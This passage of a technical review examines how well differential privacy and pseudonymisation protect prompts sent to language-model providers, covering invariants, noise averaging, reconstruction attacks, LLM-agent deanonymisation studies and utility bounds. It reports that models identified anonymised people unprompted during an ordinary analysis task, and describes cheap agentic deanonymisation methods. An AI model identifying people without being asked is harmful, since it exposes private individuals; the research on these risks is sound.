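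The Bureau's actual procedure does not meet even the narrowed definition. It exchanged households in pairs, and pairwise exchanges cannot produce every arrangement that fits the published totals, so it has the same support problem as CusText. Outsiders also cannot check the procedure in full, because the Bureau kept many details secret. For *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) had to piece together a version from Bureau publications, court documents and interviews.

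The swapping precedent shows that a method designed without differential privacy in mind can have a provable guarantee once someone states its invariants. How far this carries over to prompts depends on why each invariant is there. The law requires exact state totals, but most of swapping's invariants were by-products of its design, which Bailie and colleagues find harder to justify. In the Keller letter, the instruction resembles a state total because the provider cannot draft anything without it. The diagnosis reaches the provider unchanged only because the detector does not mark illnesses. It also describes one person, whereas a state total sums over hundreds of thousands of people or more.

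### Too many invariants

Each additional invariant removes pairs of inputs from the comparison, so the reported ε can only fall or stay the same. Bailie and colleagues calculated the ε that swapping would have given for the 2020 data. If 5% of households swap freely across the counties of a state, ε is 19.36. If they swap only with households of the same size in the same small neighbourhood, ε falls to 11.37, because far more counts are then exact. Swapping half of all households across the state gives 16.42, which is higher than the ε for the local 5% swap even though it moves more households over longer distances.

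The same thing happens with prompts. Suppose a tool encrypts names and adds noise to ages at ε = 1 per year. If the developer removes ages from the detector's list, the reported ε drops to zero (apart from the tiny chance of breaking the cipher), but the provider sees Maria's real age, 47. If the detector marks nothing, the whole prompt becomes an invariant. No two different prompts then agree on c, so a tool that sends every prompt unaltered satisfies the definition at ε = 0.

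A badly chosen unit can have the same effect. Suppose the unit is a single mention of a name, and a letter mentions Keller twice. If the tool reuses stand-ins within a prompt, the pattern of repeats is an invariant, as the case against term replacement showed. Changing only one mention to Brandt breaks that pattern, so the letter has no neighbour with a different name. The tool could then leave every name that occurs twice unchanged and still satisfy the definition. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) states the general result that if no inputs are neighbours, even a mechanism that publishes its input satisfies ε = 0.

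Swapping has this problem too, because moving a single household would change the total for its county. Bailie and colleagues solve it by comparing all inputs that share the invariants, however many records differ. Replacing both mentions of Keller then counts as a distance of two, so the permitted loss is 2ε. *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics* (2024) instead widens the neighbour relation until every possible database has a neighbour.

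A narrowed definition can obey the composition and post-processing rules and still be unsafe. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2022) examines two relaxations that obey both rules and shows that an attacker can reconstruct a significant portion of the data even when the stated privacy loss is arbitrarily low.

These results show that a prompt tool cannot be judged by its ε alone. Bailie and colleagues accept this and insist that a guarantee list its invariants. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) similarly proposes that the most detailed entries in a public register would name all unprotected quantities.

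A list of invariants is harder to write for prompts than for a census. The Census Bureau can publish its invariants in advance, but a prompt tool's invariants are whatever the detector leaves unmarked, and that can depend on the name the user wants to hide, as it does with Adomite.

### The same age in many prompts

Even a well-stated guarantee for one prompt weakens as prompts accumulate. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) notes that earlier work, including Preempt, assesses privacy for one sanitised text at a time.

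Suppose the personnel office mentions Maria's age in many letters, and the device adds fresh noise each time using Preempt's mechanism at ε = 1 per year. A single reported age has a standard deviation of 2.8 years, but the provider can average the reports. The average over n letters has a standard deviation of 2.8/√n, which is 0.56 years for 25 letters and 0.28 for 100. Rounded to a whole year, the average equals her true age, 47, about 63% of the time after 25 letters and about 93% after 100.

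The provider can do better by taking the median, which suits this kind of noise. The median is wrong only if more than half of the reports fall on the same side of 47, and it gives the right age about 79% of the time after 25 letters and 99% after 100. The formal guarantee weakens too, as the permitted loss between 47 and 48 grows from 1 for one letter to 25 for 25 letters and 100 for 100. The provider needs to know which letters concern the same person, and it can tell if a name always has the same stand-in.

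The standard remedy is to draw the noise once and reuse the result. If the device turns 47 into 45 in the first letter, it reports 45 in every later one, and the provider learns nothing more about the age from the repeats. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* traces this approach to systems that collect usage statistics from people's devices, such as Google's RAPPOR, which permanently stores one randomised response per value. Reusing the result also prevents Maria's age from jumping from 44 to 49 within a week in the prompts sent to the model.

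However, reusing a noisy value can link letters about the same person. An age of 45 identifies few people, but a noisy salary of €83,417 that recurs in ten letters links them almost as reliably as a name does, even if the device gives the name a new stand-in each time. If the device keeps one noisy value for each true value, two managers who are both 47 appear with the same noisy age, and the provider can infer that they are probably the same age. If it keeps one for each person, it has to recognise that "Maria", "Ms Keller" and "the plant manager" are the same person. Either way, it needs a stored table or a way to derive the noise from a secret key, and with a key the guarantee depends on the cipher again.

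### Terms that depend on each other

Reusing a noisy report helps only if the true value is exactly the same. Next year Maria will be 48, and her salary may rise by a percentage that the provider can look up in a wage agreement. The device then draws new noise, and the provider can combine the old and new reports. Bailie and colleagues raise this problem for censuses ten years apart, where many people's answers differ only in that they are ten years older.

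A single prompt can also contain related terms. If the device adds noise at ε = 1 per year to both Maria's age and her birth year, 1979, the provider has two noisy readings of one fact, and the permitted loss between ages 47 and 48 is 2. Composition still holds however the terms are related, provided the tool counts both, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do.

Counting related terms fails when one of them is an invariant. Suppose the detector marks the age but not "born in 1979". The narrowed guarantee compares the real letter with one in which a woman born in 1979 is 49. It holds, because the noisy age alone will not let the provider be sure which letter is real. But nobody would consider the second letter possible, and the provider can work out the age from the birth year. A town and an employer can be related in the same way. If only one company has a plant in Ulm, encrypting the company's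 name does not hide the employer while "Ulm" remains in the text.

A developer can't assume that such relations are rare, because language models can predict text only to the extent that words depend on one another. Bailie and colleagues note that a differential privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the method in full, but that knowing how the people in the data are related can weaken it. The Pufferfish framework, which Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published in 2014, addresses this by requiring the designer to specify the secrets and the beliefs an adversary may hold about how the data are related. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) draws on Pufferfish for multi-turn conversations.

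A designer can write such a specification for a table with fixed columns. For free text, it would have to cover almost anything a reader might know about the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that, for training data, both data sanitisation and differential privacy rest on assumptions too narrow for the breadth of natural language.

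### Whose view the guarantee limits

Two tools can protect the same terms at the same ε against different readers. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to let patients search its medical records through a language model. The hospital first has a model paraphrase each document, so that readers of the paraphrase cannot recover names, dates and other tagged terms. The model that writes the paraphrase sees the original text.

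The method divides the tagged terms into groups, such as all names or all dates. For each new token of the paraphrase, it runs the model once on the document without any tagged terms and once for each group with only that group restored. It then mixes the resulting probabilities, keeping the influence of the restored terms within a preset limit, and draws the token from the mixture. Two documents are neighbours if they differ only in whether one entire group is present. All placeholders have the same length, so the size of a gap reveals nothing about what was removed.

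The loss accumulates over the output here, because each token the model writes is another release. For paraphrases of up to 900 tokens, Thareja and colleagues report values of ε between 16 and 66 at δ = 0.001. About 6.9 of each value is a fixed amount from converting one form of the definition into another. At ε = 16, the formal guarantee would allow a 1% suspicion to rise to practical certainty.

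In their attacks on court judgments, the protection was much stronger than that. An attacker had to pick the true term from five candidates, so blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The best attack succeeded 63% of the time on paraphrases of the full text and 26% to 29% with DP-Fusion. However, deleting the tagged terms before paraphrasing held the best attack to 28%, and the text was almost as good.

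The guarantee covers only what a tagger marks, so it depends on that tagger as Preempt's depends on its annotator. Thareja and colleagues also assume that one group reveals nothing about another. A letter that gives an age and a birth year would violate this assumption if the tagger put the two in different groups.

If a provider ran DP-Fusion on the Keller letter, it would hold the whole letter, and the ε would limit only what later readers of the answer could learn. If the personnel office ran DP-Fusion on its own machine and sent only the paraphrase, the ε would limit what the provider could learn about the tagged terms. The office would need a local model, because the method uses the model's probabilities for every token. Liu and colleagues therefore class DP-Fusion as protection for whoever runs the model, and developed their own system for users who have to alter a prompt before it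 leaves the device.

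## What the provider can infer from the text left in place

If a tool hides only the name and age in Maria Keller's letter, the provider can still connect the diagnosis to her without breaking a cipher or removing any noise. The provider knows her employer because it invoices the company, and the company's website names the manager of each plant.

Hiding the town as well may not stop the provider from identifying the manager. If the company has six plants, the letter could be about any of six managers. Suppose public profiles show that they are 34, 39, 47, 55, 58 and 61 years old, and the device has changed 47 to 45 using Preempt's noise at ε = 1 per year of age. Before reading the age, the provider gives each manager a 17% chance of being the one in the letter. After reading "45", it can be about 85% sure that the letter is about the 47-year-old, because this noise seldom moves an age by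 six years or more. The guarantee permits this inference because its limit on the privacy loss between 47 and each of the other five ages is 8 or more.

### Why a successful attack does not refute a theorem

By the post-processing rule, no attack on a sanitised prompt can use it to shift the odds between two neighbouring prompts by more than a factor of e^ε, whether the attacker relies on web searches, a language model or human investigators. Researchers can still recover something that a tool was supposed to hide without contradicting this guarantee. The ε may have been so large that the theorem allowed the attack, or the theorem may not compare prompts that differ in the recovered fact. The attacker may also have held most of the evidence beforehand, in which case it belongs in the starting probability p. If none of these explanations applies, there is a mistake in the proof or the software.

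With the name in the Ulm letter encrypted, the guarantee compares the letter about Keller with the same letter about Tobias Brandt, and the stand-in name does not change the provider's odds between the two. But those odds were already uneven, because the website lists who runs the Ulm plant. The guarantee also does not cover the diagnosis, because it is an invariant.

### The best possible guess at a replaced word

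Tools that randomise every word leave less of the text in place, but the noisy words still carry information about each other. In 2024, a team that included the lead developers of InferDPT worked out the best guess an attacker can make. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, assume that the attacker knows the mechanism, and therefore the probability Pr(y | x) that the word x becomes y. The attacker also knows how common each word is, Pr(x). By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees y should guess the word x for which

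Pr(y | x) · Pr(x)

is largest. No other strategy does better, because anyone who sometimes picks a less probable word is right less often on average. If the attacker also considers the noisy words around y, written c, the product gains a third factor:

Pr(y | x) · Pr(x) · Pr(c | x, y).

The earlier example with four illnesses shows how much the third factor can matter. At ε = 2, the device sends "Parkinson's" 29% of the time if the true word is Huntington's and 19% of the time if it is influenza. Suppose the provider considers only these two illnesses and knows that influenza is 99 times as common in letters to employers. After reading "Parkinson's", it should give Huntington's a probability of less than 2% and guess influenza.

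But the rest of the letter contains a request for shorter hours. If such a request is 1,000 times as likely to accompany Huntington's as influenza, the probability of Huntington's rises to about 94%. The replaced word multiplied the odds by only 1.6, well below the 7.4 that the guarantee permits. The factor of 1,000 comes from the context, which a guarantee for one word does not cover. A guarantee for the whole letter would limit the total, but at ε = 2 per word that limit is e^44.

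The third factor is hard to calculate because c can be almost any sequence of words. Tong and colleagues approximate it with BERT, an older language model, which they train to judge whether a candidate word fits the noisy text around it. The attacker uses 1,000 sentences of the same kind as the private ones to estimate word frequencies and train this model. A company that hosts a chatbot has far more text of this kind.

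The attack was tested against SanText+ and CusText+ on film reviews, news articles, question-and-answer pairs and Yelp reviews. It was compared with three older attacks that each use only part of the available information. One picks the word closest in meaning to the replacement, another trains a model to map replacements back to originals, and the third blanks out the replacement and predicts the word from its context.

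On film reviews, with CusText+ at ε = 4, the new attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive words. The headline figure is a 46.4% relative improvement over the older attack, a trained model. That puts the older attack at about 34%, a difference of about 16 percentage points. Context contributed little of this difference, since the new attack recovered 47.0% of the words without it.

A success rate of 50% is compatible with the guarantee. Each word in CusText+ has 20 possible originals, and if all were equally common, ε = 4 would allow correct guesses up to 74% of the time. Some of the correct guesses may also come from word frequency alone. The groups of words are public, so if one word in a group is much more common than the others, an attacker who always guesses it will often be right even at ε = 0.

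The attack without context recovered 18% of the sensitive words in film reviews sanitised with SanText+ at ε = 2, 65% at ε = 2.8 and 84% at ε = 3.2. In their own test, Yue and colleagues classified sanitised reviews with 84% accuracy at ε = 3. If the two teams' settings are comparable, the text becomes useful at about the same ε at which the attack can recover most of its sensitive words.

The attack depends on being trained on text similar to the text it is used on. When Tong and colleagues trained it on film reviews and applied it to question-and-answer pairs, it did only about as well as the older attacks. Its success rate includes only exact matches, so guessing "Parkinson's" when the original word was "Huntington's" counts as a failure.

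Still, testing a tool against the best possible attack is more informative than testing it against an improvised one, because if the best attack fails, no other attack that uses the same information will do better. This holds strictly only for the version without context, because the researchers could only approximate the limit for the version with context.

### Reconstruction with language models

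A large language model captures much more about which words belong together than the BERT model did. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, scrambled short Wikipedia passages with MadLib, an early tool that adds noise to each word's embedding. They then gave language models an example of a scrambled text with its original and asked the models to restore the other scrambled texts. In a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest, "Copenhagen, Denmark" had become "lewisham river netherlands". GPT-4 restored the city, the country, the venue and the name of the previous year's winner.

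At ε = 12 per word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered at least one hidden name, date or other sensitive item in 94% of the passages. At ε = 4, no model did so in more than 12%. The share of hidden items recovered was lower, at most 57% at ε = 12, 29% at ε = 8 and 1.5% at ε = 4.

The test favoured the attacker, because the passages described public events and the researchers assumed that the models had seen them in training. To check how much this mattered, they trained smaller open models to undo the noise and tested them on passages the models had not seen. The best one recovered something from 64% of the passages at ε = 12 and 45% at ε = 8. With Enron e-mails, which are more like prompts, the same model recovered something from 58% at ε = 12, 39% at ε = 8 and 5% at ε = 4.

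These results fit the theorem well, although Pang and colleagues present them as evidence that language models can invert what differential privacy was supposed to make irreversible. An ε of 12 for each of several dozen words permits almost any inference about the passage, and the attack largely fails once ε is small. The newest models they used date from 2024, and current ones may recover more at ε = 8 or 12. A sufficiently small ε for the whole text would protect it against any future model, but with a large ε the protection depends on how good the attackers' models are.

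Meisenbacher and colleagues found that the same kind of reconstruction can also protect the writer. They tested SanText+, MadLib, a variant of MadLib with a different distance measure, and 1-Diffractor, which arranges the vocabulary in a line and moves each word along it. The texts were 17,295 Yelp reviews by ten authors, 12,283 Enron e-mails by 28 employees and 709 posts by 50 members of a mental health forum. The total budget per document ranged from 7 to 6,098, depending on the mechanism and the collection. All documents in a collection had the same budget, so long ones got much more noise per word than short ones.

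The researchers then asked a language model to restore each sanitised text and measured how well two classifiers could identify its author. One was trained on the original texts, and the other on texts altered in the same way as the ones under attack. On unaltered text, the score was 95% for the Yelp reviews and 38% for the e-mails. The table shows the scores before and after reconstruction by GPT-4o mini.

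| Texts and mechanism | ε per document | Attacker trained on original texts | Attacker trained on altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, MadLib | 208 | 20% → 11% | 74% → 26% |
| Yelp, 1-Diffractor | 20 | 47% → 59% | 88% → 81% |
| Enron, MadLib | 1,541 | 15% → 29% | 33% → 31% |
| Enron, 1-Diffractor | 7 | 9% → 29% | 27% → 25% |

Reconstruction usually helped attackers whose classifiers were trained only on ordinary text and hindered those whose classifiers were trained on noisy text. Under the post-processing rule, a language model that sees only the sanitised text cannot add information about the author. It can make the remaining traces of the author easier for a classifier trained on ordinary text to recognise, but it also removes some of them by rewriting the text in its own style. The forum posts provide little further evidence, because the classifiers trained on altered posts did no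 better than always naming the most frequent author.

Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction as a final step after sanitising. For a prompt, this protects the user only if their device does it before sending anything. A provider that already holds the noisy version can attack it directly or reconstruct it first, whichever works better. In their tests, two open models that users could run themselves restored the meaning about as well as the commercial ones but generally protected the writers less.

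### From clues to a name

Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can undo the replacement. An attacker may find it easier to identify the person directly from the remaining text of a pseudonymised prompt. There is fairly little research on this risk. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) classify only 5.8% of published work on language models and privacy as being about inferring personal attributes, such as a writer's location or occupation, from ordinary text. Much of that work predates large language models.

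Writing style is one clue that replacing terms leaves in place. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning and attributed news articles to their authors with high accuracy. They could reduce this risk by having a model rewrite the articles, guided by the features that had revealed the author. In the personnel office, though, style would help identify the employee who typed the letter rather than Maria.

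The content of a text can reveal more than its style. Three studies from 2026 gave language-model agents text without direct identifiers and let them search the web for the person behind it.

| Study | Text | Correctly identified | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Interviews with scientists | 6 of 24 | All 24 discussed published work |
| Lermen and colleagues | Interviews from the same collection | 9 of 33 | All 33 discussed past research |
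| Lermen and colleagues | Profiles from the forum Hacker News | 226 of 338 | The users had linked their real identities |
| Ko and colleagues | AOL search histories | 10 of 40 | The histories kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests |

In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews in which 125 scientists describe how they use AI, with some details redacted. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched six of the interviews to specific publications. Each match took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. The others narrow the possibilities to a few co-authors. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was a courtesy, not a privacy safeguard.

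In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) identified nine scientists from the same collection, but two other matches were wrong. Their larger test used people who had linked their Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, user names and links but kept institutions, demographic details and interests. The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers warn that these people are easier to find than most because they had not tried to stay anonymous. The researchers expect the low rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other users better than the share of people identified.

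A tool that also replaced employers and towns would have removed some of the clues. But a provider may have more to work with than these researchers did, because it can see the user's account, payment details and earlier prompts. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models add little to what a skilled investigator could find out but greatly reduce the cost. This weakens the common assumption, made by Agyemang and colleagues among others, that the provider does not single out individual users. At a few dollars per person, a provider could investigate its users without first choosing whom to target.

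AOL's search histories, published in 2006, come closest to a long series of prompts. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used only histories with more than 200 queries and discarded those in which people had searched for their own name. They counted an identification only if they could confirm it from public evidence, so the agent may have been right in more than the ten cases they counted. They also point out that once someone attaches a name to a history, every query in it about illness, debt or a lawsuit is linked to that person. Similarly, if a tool gives Maria the same stand-in in every letter, a single letter that identifies her links all the others to her.

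Ko and colleagues also tested whether models identify people without being asked to. They gave the models a harmless analysis task with an anonymised source and a second source containing matching clues. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When explicitly asked to identify someone, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. A standing instruction to respect privacy suppressed identification, but the models then did their tasks less well. The models were given both sources, unlike a model answering a single letter. A chatbot that can search the web or remember earlier conversations is closer to the test conditions, so the provider's logs might end up containing a name that nobody had looked for.

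### Choosing what to hide by what it reveals

*PromptGraph*, published in July 2026, tries to hide such clues as well as names and numbers. The device divides the prompt into short passages and gives each a privacy score. A passage scores highly if a detector recognises it as sensitive, or if masking it makes a sensitive attribute much harder for a local model to infer. In the Keller letter, "Huntington's disease" would probably score highly for health even if no detector had a category for illnesses.

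The device also estimates how much each passage helps to make sense of the others, since removing one that many others depend on would damage the model's answer. It then hides passages one at a time, starting where the gain in privacy most exceeds the damage, and stops when the damage from hiding another would exceed the gain. The placeholders do not show what type of information they replace, so the provider cannot tell from a placeholder alone whether it stands for an illness or a town.

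The researchers measured how often an attacker on the provider's side could recover a hidden value exactly, and how often it could infer the value's meaning or what kind of sensitive information it was. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the hosted model.

| Method | Exact value recovered | Attribute inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns only | 9% | 70% |
| HaS, which replaces entities and restores them later | 28% | 71% |
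| InferDPT | 8% | 47% |
| PromptGraph | 5% | 35% |
| PromptGraph without its score for contextual clues | 23% | 56% |

HaS is the closest to ordinary pseudonymisation, and the attacker still inferred the attribute about 70% of the time. The last row shows that most of PromptGraph's advantage over HaS comes from looking for contextual clues. Even when it looked for them, about a third of the attribute attacks succeeded. PromptGraph has no differential privacy guarantee, so these rates apply only to the attacks and texts tested.

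The threat model also excludes attacks that use records about the particular user, and the tests cover only single prompts. The evaluation therefore doesn't cover a provider that uses the company website, the invoice or last month's letters about the same manager. If the device hid the diagnosis, these sources would not expose Maria's illness either. But if it hid her name and the town and left the diagnosis in place, the 35% would be a poor guide to her risk.

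### The reply that differential privacy never ruled this out

Defenders of prompt tools can answer that differential privacy was never meant to prevent inference from related facts. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) describes the guarantees of differential privacy as relative bounds. The provider cannot reliably tell neighbouring prompts apart, but it can still learn whatever they all have in common. In the paper's example, a user asks about a medication and the device replaces its name with that of a similar drug. The provider can't be sure which drug the user takes, but it has a good idea of the illness. The paper connects this with an older ideal, named after the statistician Tore Dalenius, under which nobody could learn anything from the released data, which would make the data useless.

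The reply describes the theorem correctly. For a database, it is also a good reason not to worry about such inferences, because people face almost the same ones whether or not their data is included, as with the smokers in the earlier example.

A prompt is different, because the provider would not know that the manager of the Ulm plant is ill if the personnel office had never sent the letter. All the neighbouring prompts contain this fact, which concerns one person and is not a general finding about plant managers. The strict local definition covers this case because it compares the letter with every other possible prompt, including one about the canteen menu. Guarantees that hold the rest of the text fixed omit that comparison, so their developers cannot defend them with an argument that depends on it.

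The reply does help a user whose secret is the term itself. The rest of a typical prompt is unrelated to the digits of a card number, so it gives the provider little help in guessing them. Ganesh and colleagues describe another such user, a non-native speaker who wants help with casual e-mails without sharing unnecessary personal details. They consider simple sanitising adequate for this user. They consider both simple sanitising and differential privacy unsuitable for an employee who works with confidential company documents, because the loss of quality would be too great.

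They also criticise how researchers present these tools. Of the 31 papers on prompt privacy they examined, more than half discussed no limitations, and more than three quarters offered a general solution instead of one for a specific use. They worry that this gives users a false sense of security and leads them to share more than they otherwise would.

Someone who wants to keep a fact from the provider can start by imagining the prompt with that fact changed. For Maria, that is a letter in which the manager of the Ulm plant is healthy or has another illness. If the guarantee does not cover the difference between this letter and the real one, its ε does not limit what the provider can infer about her diagnosis. Her colleague in the personnel office could leave the diagnosis out, since a model can draft a request for shorter hours without being given the reason.

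## How much usefulness a guarantee costs

The personnel office can leave Maria Keller's diagnosis out of the prompt, but not the request for a letter, because the provider has to know what to write. A guarantee that covers the whole prompt must also hide the request, and a short calculation gives the smallest ε at which the provider can still answer correctly.

### The smallest ε that allows a correct answer

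Suppose the office might send any of K requests, and no answer is right for more than one of them. For example, it might want a letter asking for shorter hours, a parking space, a new chair or any of a thousand other things. The device applies a mechanism that satisfies local differential privacy at ε for whole prompts. The provider's model answers the sanitised prompt correctly with probability p, whichever request the user made.

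The provider works only from the sanitised prompt, so by the post-processing rule the guarantee also holds for its answer. A user who wants a parking space gets a parking letter with probability p. A user who wants shorter hours must therefore get a parking letter with probability at least p·e^−ε. The same is true of each of the other K − 1 wrong letters. One answer cannot be two of these letters at once, so their probabilities add up, and the total cannot exceed 1 − p, the probability of a wrong answer:

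(K − 1) · p · e^−ε ≤ 1 − p.

Rearranging gives

e^ε ≥ p(K − 1)/(1 − p).

The table shows the smallest possible ε for different numbers of requests and rates of correct answers.

| Possible requests | Right 50% of the time | Right 90% | Right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

At ε = 9.1, a provider that is 1% sure what the request is can become 99% sure. At ε = 1, with a thousand possible requests, the answer can be right at most about once in 370 attempts.

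No mechanism can beat this bound, and randomised response over the K requests reaches it exactly if the model correctly answers every request it receives. Real prompts have far more than a million alternatives. If ten words in a sentence could each take ten meanings, there are ten billion sentences with different translations, and a translator that is right 90% of the time needs an ε of at least 25.

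Privacy researchers call this a packing argument. *Private Rank Aggregation in Central and Local Models* (2021) applies it to combining many people's rankings, and *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) applies it to choosing among statistical distributions. In those settings, the number of participants needed grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, divided by ε. An analyst can therefore keep ε small by recruiting more people, but a prompt comes from one person, so ε has to grow as the number of alternatives does.

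### Which assumptions matter

Relaxing some of the assumptions makes little difference to the bound. It is the same if p is the average success rate over the K requests. Under metric differential privacy, ε times the largest distance between two of the requests has to reach the same figure. A small δ replaces p with p − δ in the numerator, so δ = 0.01 lowers the minimum ε for a thousand requests only from 9.10 to 9.09. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves more generally that, for local protocols without back-and-forth, allowing a δ never makes the results more useful.

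The assumption of a single answer matters more. If the device sends several requests and the provider answers L of them, the condition becomes

e^ε ≥ p(K − L)/(L(1 − p)).

With a thousand possible requests and p = 0.9, ten answers lower the minimum ε from 9.1 to 6.8, and a hundred lower it to 4.4. With 900 answers, ε can be zero, because 900 requests drawn at random include the right one 90% of the time. The user sends extra queries instead of accepting wrong answers.

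Mai and colleagues make this trade with their decoys, although their guarantee covers only the private details. GPT-4o scored 0.900 on their business questions with decoys and 0.899 without any protection, as long as they did not shorten the prompts. Each question came with 8 to 52 plausible combinations of details on average, depending on the settings. Sharing the decoys among users with the same question cut the cost by a factor of up to 5.6.

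The bound also applies only to the provider's answer, not to what the device then does with the original prompt. A device could send a blank page and have a local model write the letter, which gives ε = 0 and possibly a perfect letter. InferDPT's repair step falls outside the bound for the same reason, as does any table that puts real names back. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, measured how much such repair adds. In their system, a local model removes or replaces sensitive statements and later works the originals back into the provider's answer. With a small general model, this last step raised the share of answers that a judge model considered at least as good as the unprotected ones by 3.5 percentage points. The gain was 7 points after they trained that model for the job, and 10 points with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.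 Repair thus works best for users with a strong local model, and these users need a provider least.

### Leaving the request outside the guarantee

Without many decoys or a capable local model, a scheme can combine a small ε with good answers only if its guarantee does not cover the request. Term replacement meets this condition because its guarantee compares the Keller letter only with letters that differ in the marked terms. These letters all need the same reply apart from the name, which the device fills in, so K is effectively 1 and the right-hand side of the bound is zero. The provider can then write a perfect letter at ε = 0 because it reads everything outside the marked terms, including the diagnosis.

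Mai and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 0.47 on the business questions with CusText's noise on every word at ε = 1. It scored 0.69 at the same ε when they narrowed the guarantee to the private details, adding noise only there, and drew replacements from a list of plausible alternatives.

*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) tests DP-Prompt, a paraphraser that applies differential privacy to the whole text. Judges considered 90% of its paraphrases private but only 8% still useful for their purpose. RUPTA, which rewrites text with a language model and has no ε, also scored high on privacy and kept most of the text's usefulness. Those privacy scores are judgements about particular texts, so they do not show that an attacker who knew the method would fail.

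A large loss of quality is not evidence of privacy. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names, places, amounts and other entities in eleven benchmarks with numbered labels such as LOC-1. On RGB, which tests question answering from retrieved documents, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. The provider still received every other word of those documents unchanged, so the privacy loss for whole prompts was infinite. On puzzles that take several steps of reasoning, the same model scored 0.70 with numbered labels and 0.52 when one uniform marker replaced every entity. The uniform marker also hid each entity's type and which mentions referred to the same entity, but it left the rest of the text just as readable.

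### What the measurements of pseudonymisation show

Xiao, Li and colleagues report one of the most favourable results for pseudonymisation in *Say Something Else* (April 2026). They tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, as assistants that write messages on a user's behalf. In one example, a user needs time off for a job interview and does not want the manager to know about it. The assistant can leave out the reason (suppression), give a vague one (generalisation) or invent a specific one, such as a training course. Xiao and colleagues call the last option pseudonymisation, although it replaces whole facts and not just names.

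The evaluation used 792 scenarios. In each, a simulated recipient replied twice with natural follow-up questions, and another language model then read the conversation and guessed the private facts. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Strategy | Usefulness kept | Exact guesses after one message | Exact guesses after follow-up | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 27.4% | 33.6% | 6.2 |
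| Suppression | 86.6% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 8.3 |
| Generalisation | 84.7% | 13.7% | 25.5% | 11.8 |
| Pseudonymisation | 98.5% | 15.2% | 19.1% | 3.9 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the results in the last column to how natural the messages sounded. Vague or incomplete messages seemed evasive and drew more questions, while an invented reason satisfied the recipient. Suppression still ended with slightly fewer exact guesses than pseudonymisation. Pseudonymisation ranks first because the overall score multiplies privacy by usefulness. When the researchers instead averaged the two, with 70% of the weight on privacy, suppression tied with pseudonymisation.

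The privacy score gave 1 point for an exact guess, half a point for the right category and nothing otherwise, averaged over the private facts. It was 0.29 without protection, 0.22 with pseudonymisation and 0.17 with suppression. This score cannot be converted into an ε, because it measures the average success of one reader who takes the messages at face value. Suppose Maria's device always reported the opposite of the truth about her illness. That reader would always guess wrong, so the device would get a perfect score of 0. But anyone who knew the rule would learn the diagnosis with certainty, so the privacy loss would be infinite.

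The setting also differs from that of a prompt tool. The guesser saw only what the recipient saw, but the provider of the assistant's model had received the private facts to write the message. Protection was weakest when the request itself revealed the secret, such as when someone asked an employer for a flexible schedule during chemotherapy.

Hou and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary prompt tool. They replaced the names of persons, places and organisations in 1,000 examples from each of six standard datasets, had a model process the altered text, and put the originals back. Their framework detects terms, generates stand-ins and makes the replacement in separate steps, so they could combine different methods for each. The table compares the best combination for each task with the unprotected model and with a small model the user could run locally. The scores use different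 scales.

| Task and measure | Unprotected | Best pseudonymised result | Small local model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text (F1) | 79.1 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 84.3 | 83.0 | 69.9 |
| One-sentence news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 25.4 | 23.0 | 18.9 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 12.2 | 10.5 | 8.0 |

Scores on the remaining datasets, longer news summaries and chat summaries, stayed above 95% of the unprotected score. No single combination achieved all of these results. The simplest one, which replaces entities with random ones of the same type, kept about 97% of the unprotected score on the first two tasks in the table, 89% on the news summaries and 81% on translation.

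The losses would probably be larger in a tool that hid everything it was supposed to, because the best detector found only 65.7% of the entities and left the model about a third of the real names. The "cloud" model was Qwen2.5-14B running on the researchers' own machines, and its translation score of 12.2 out of 100 was poor to begin with. On every task, the best pseudonymised result beat the small model's result with the original text (last column), which supports the basic case for these tools. Some other combinations did worse than the small model, and one scored only 6.9 on translation.

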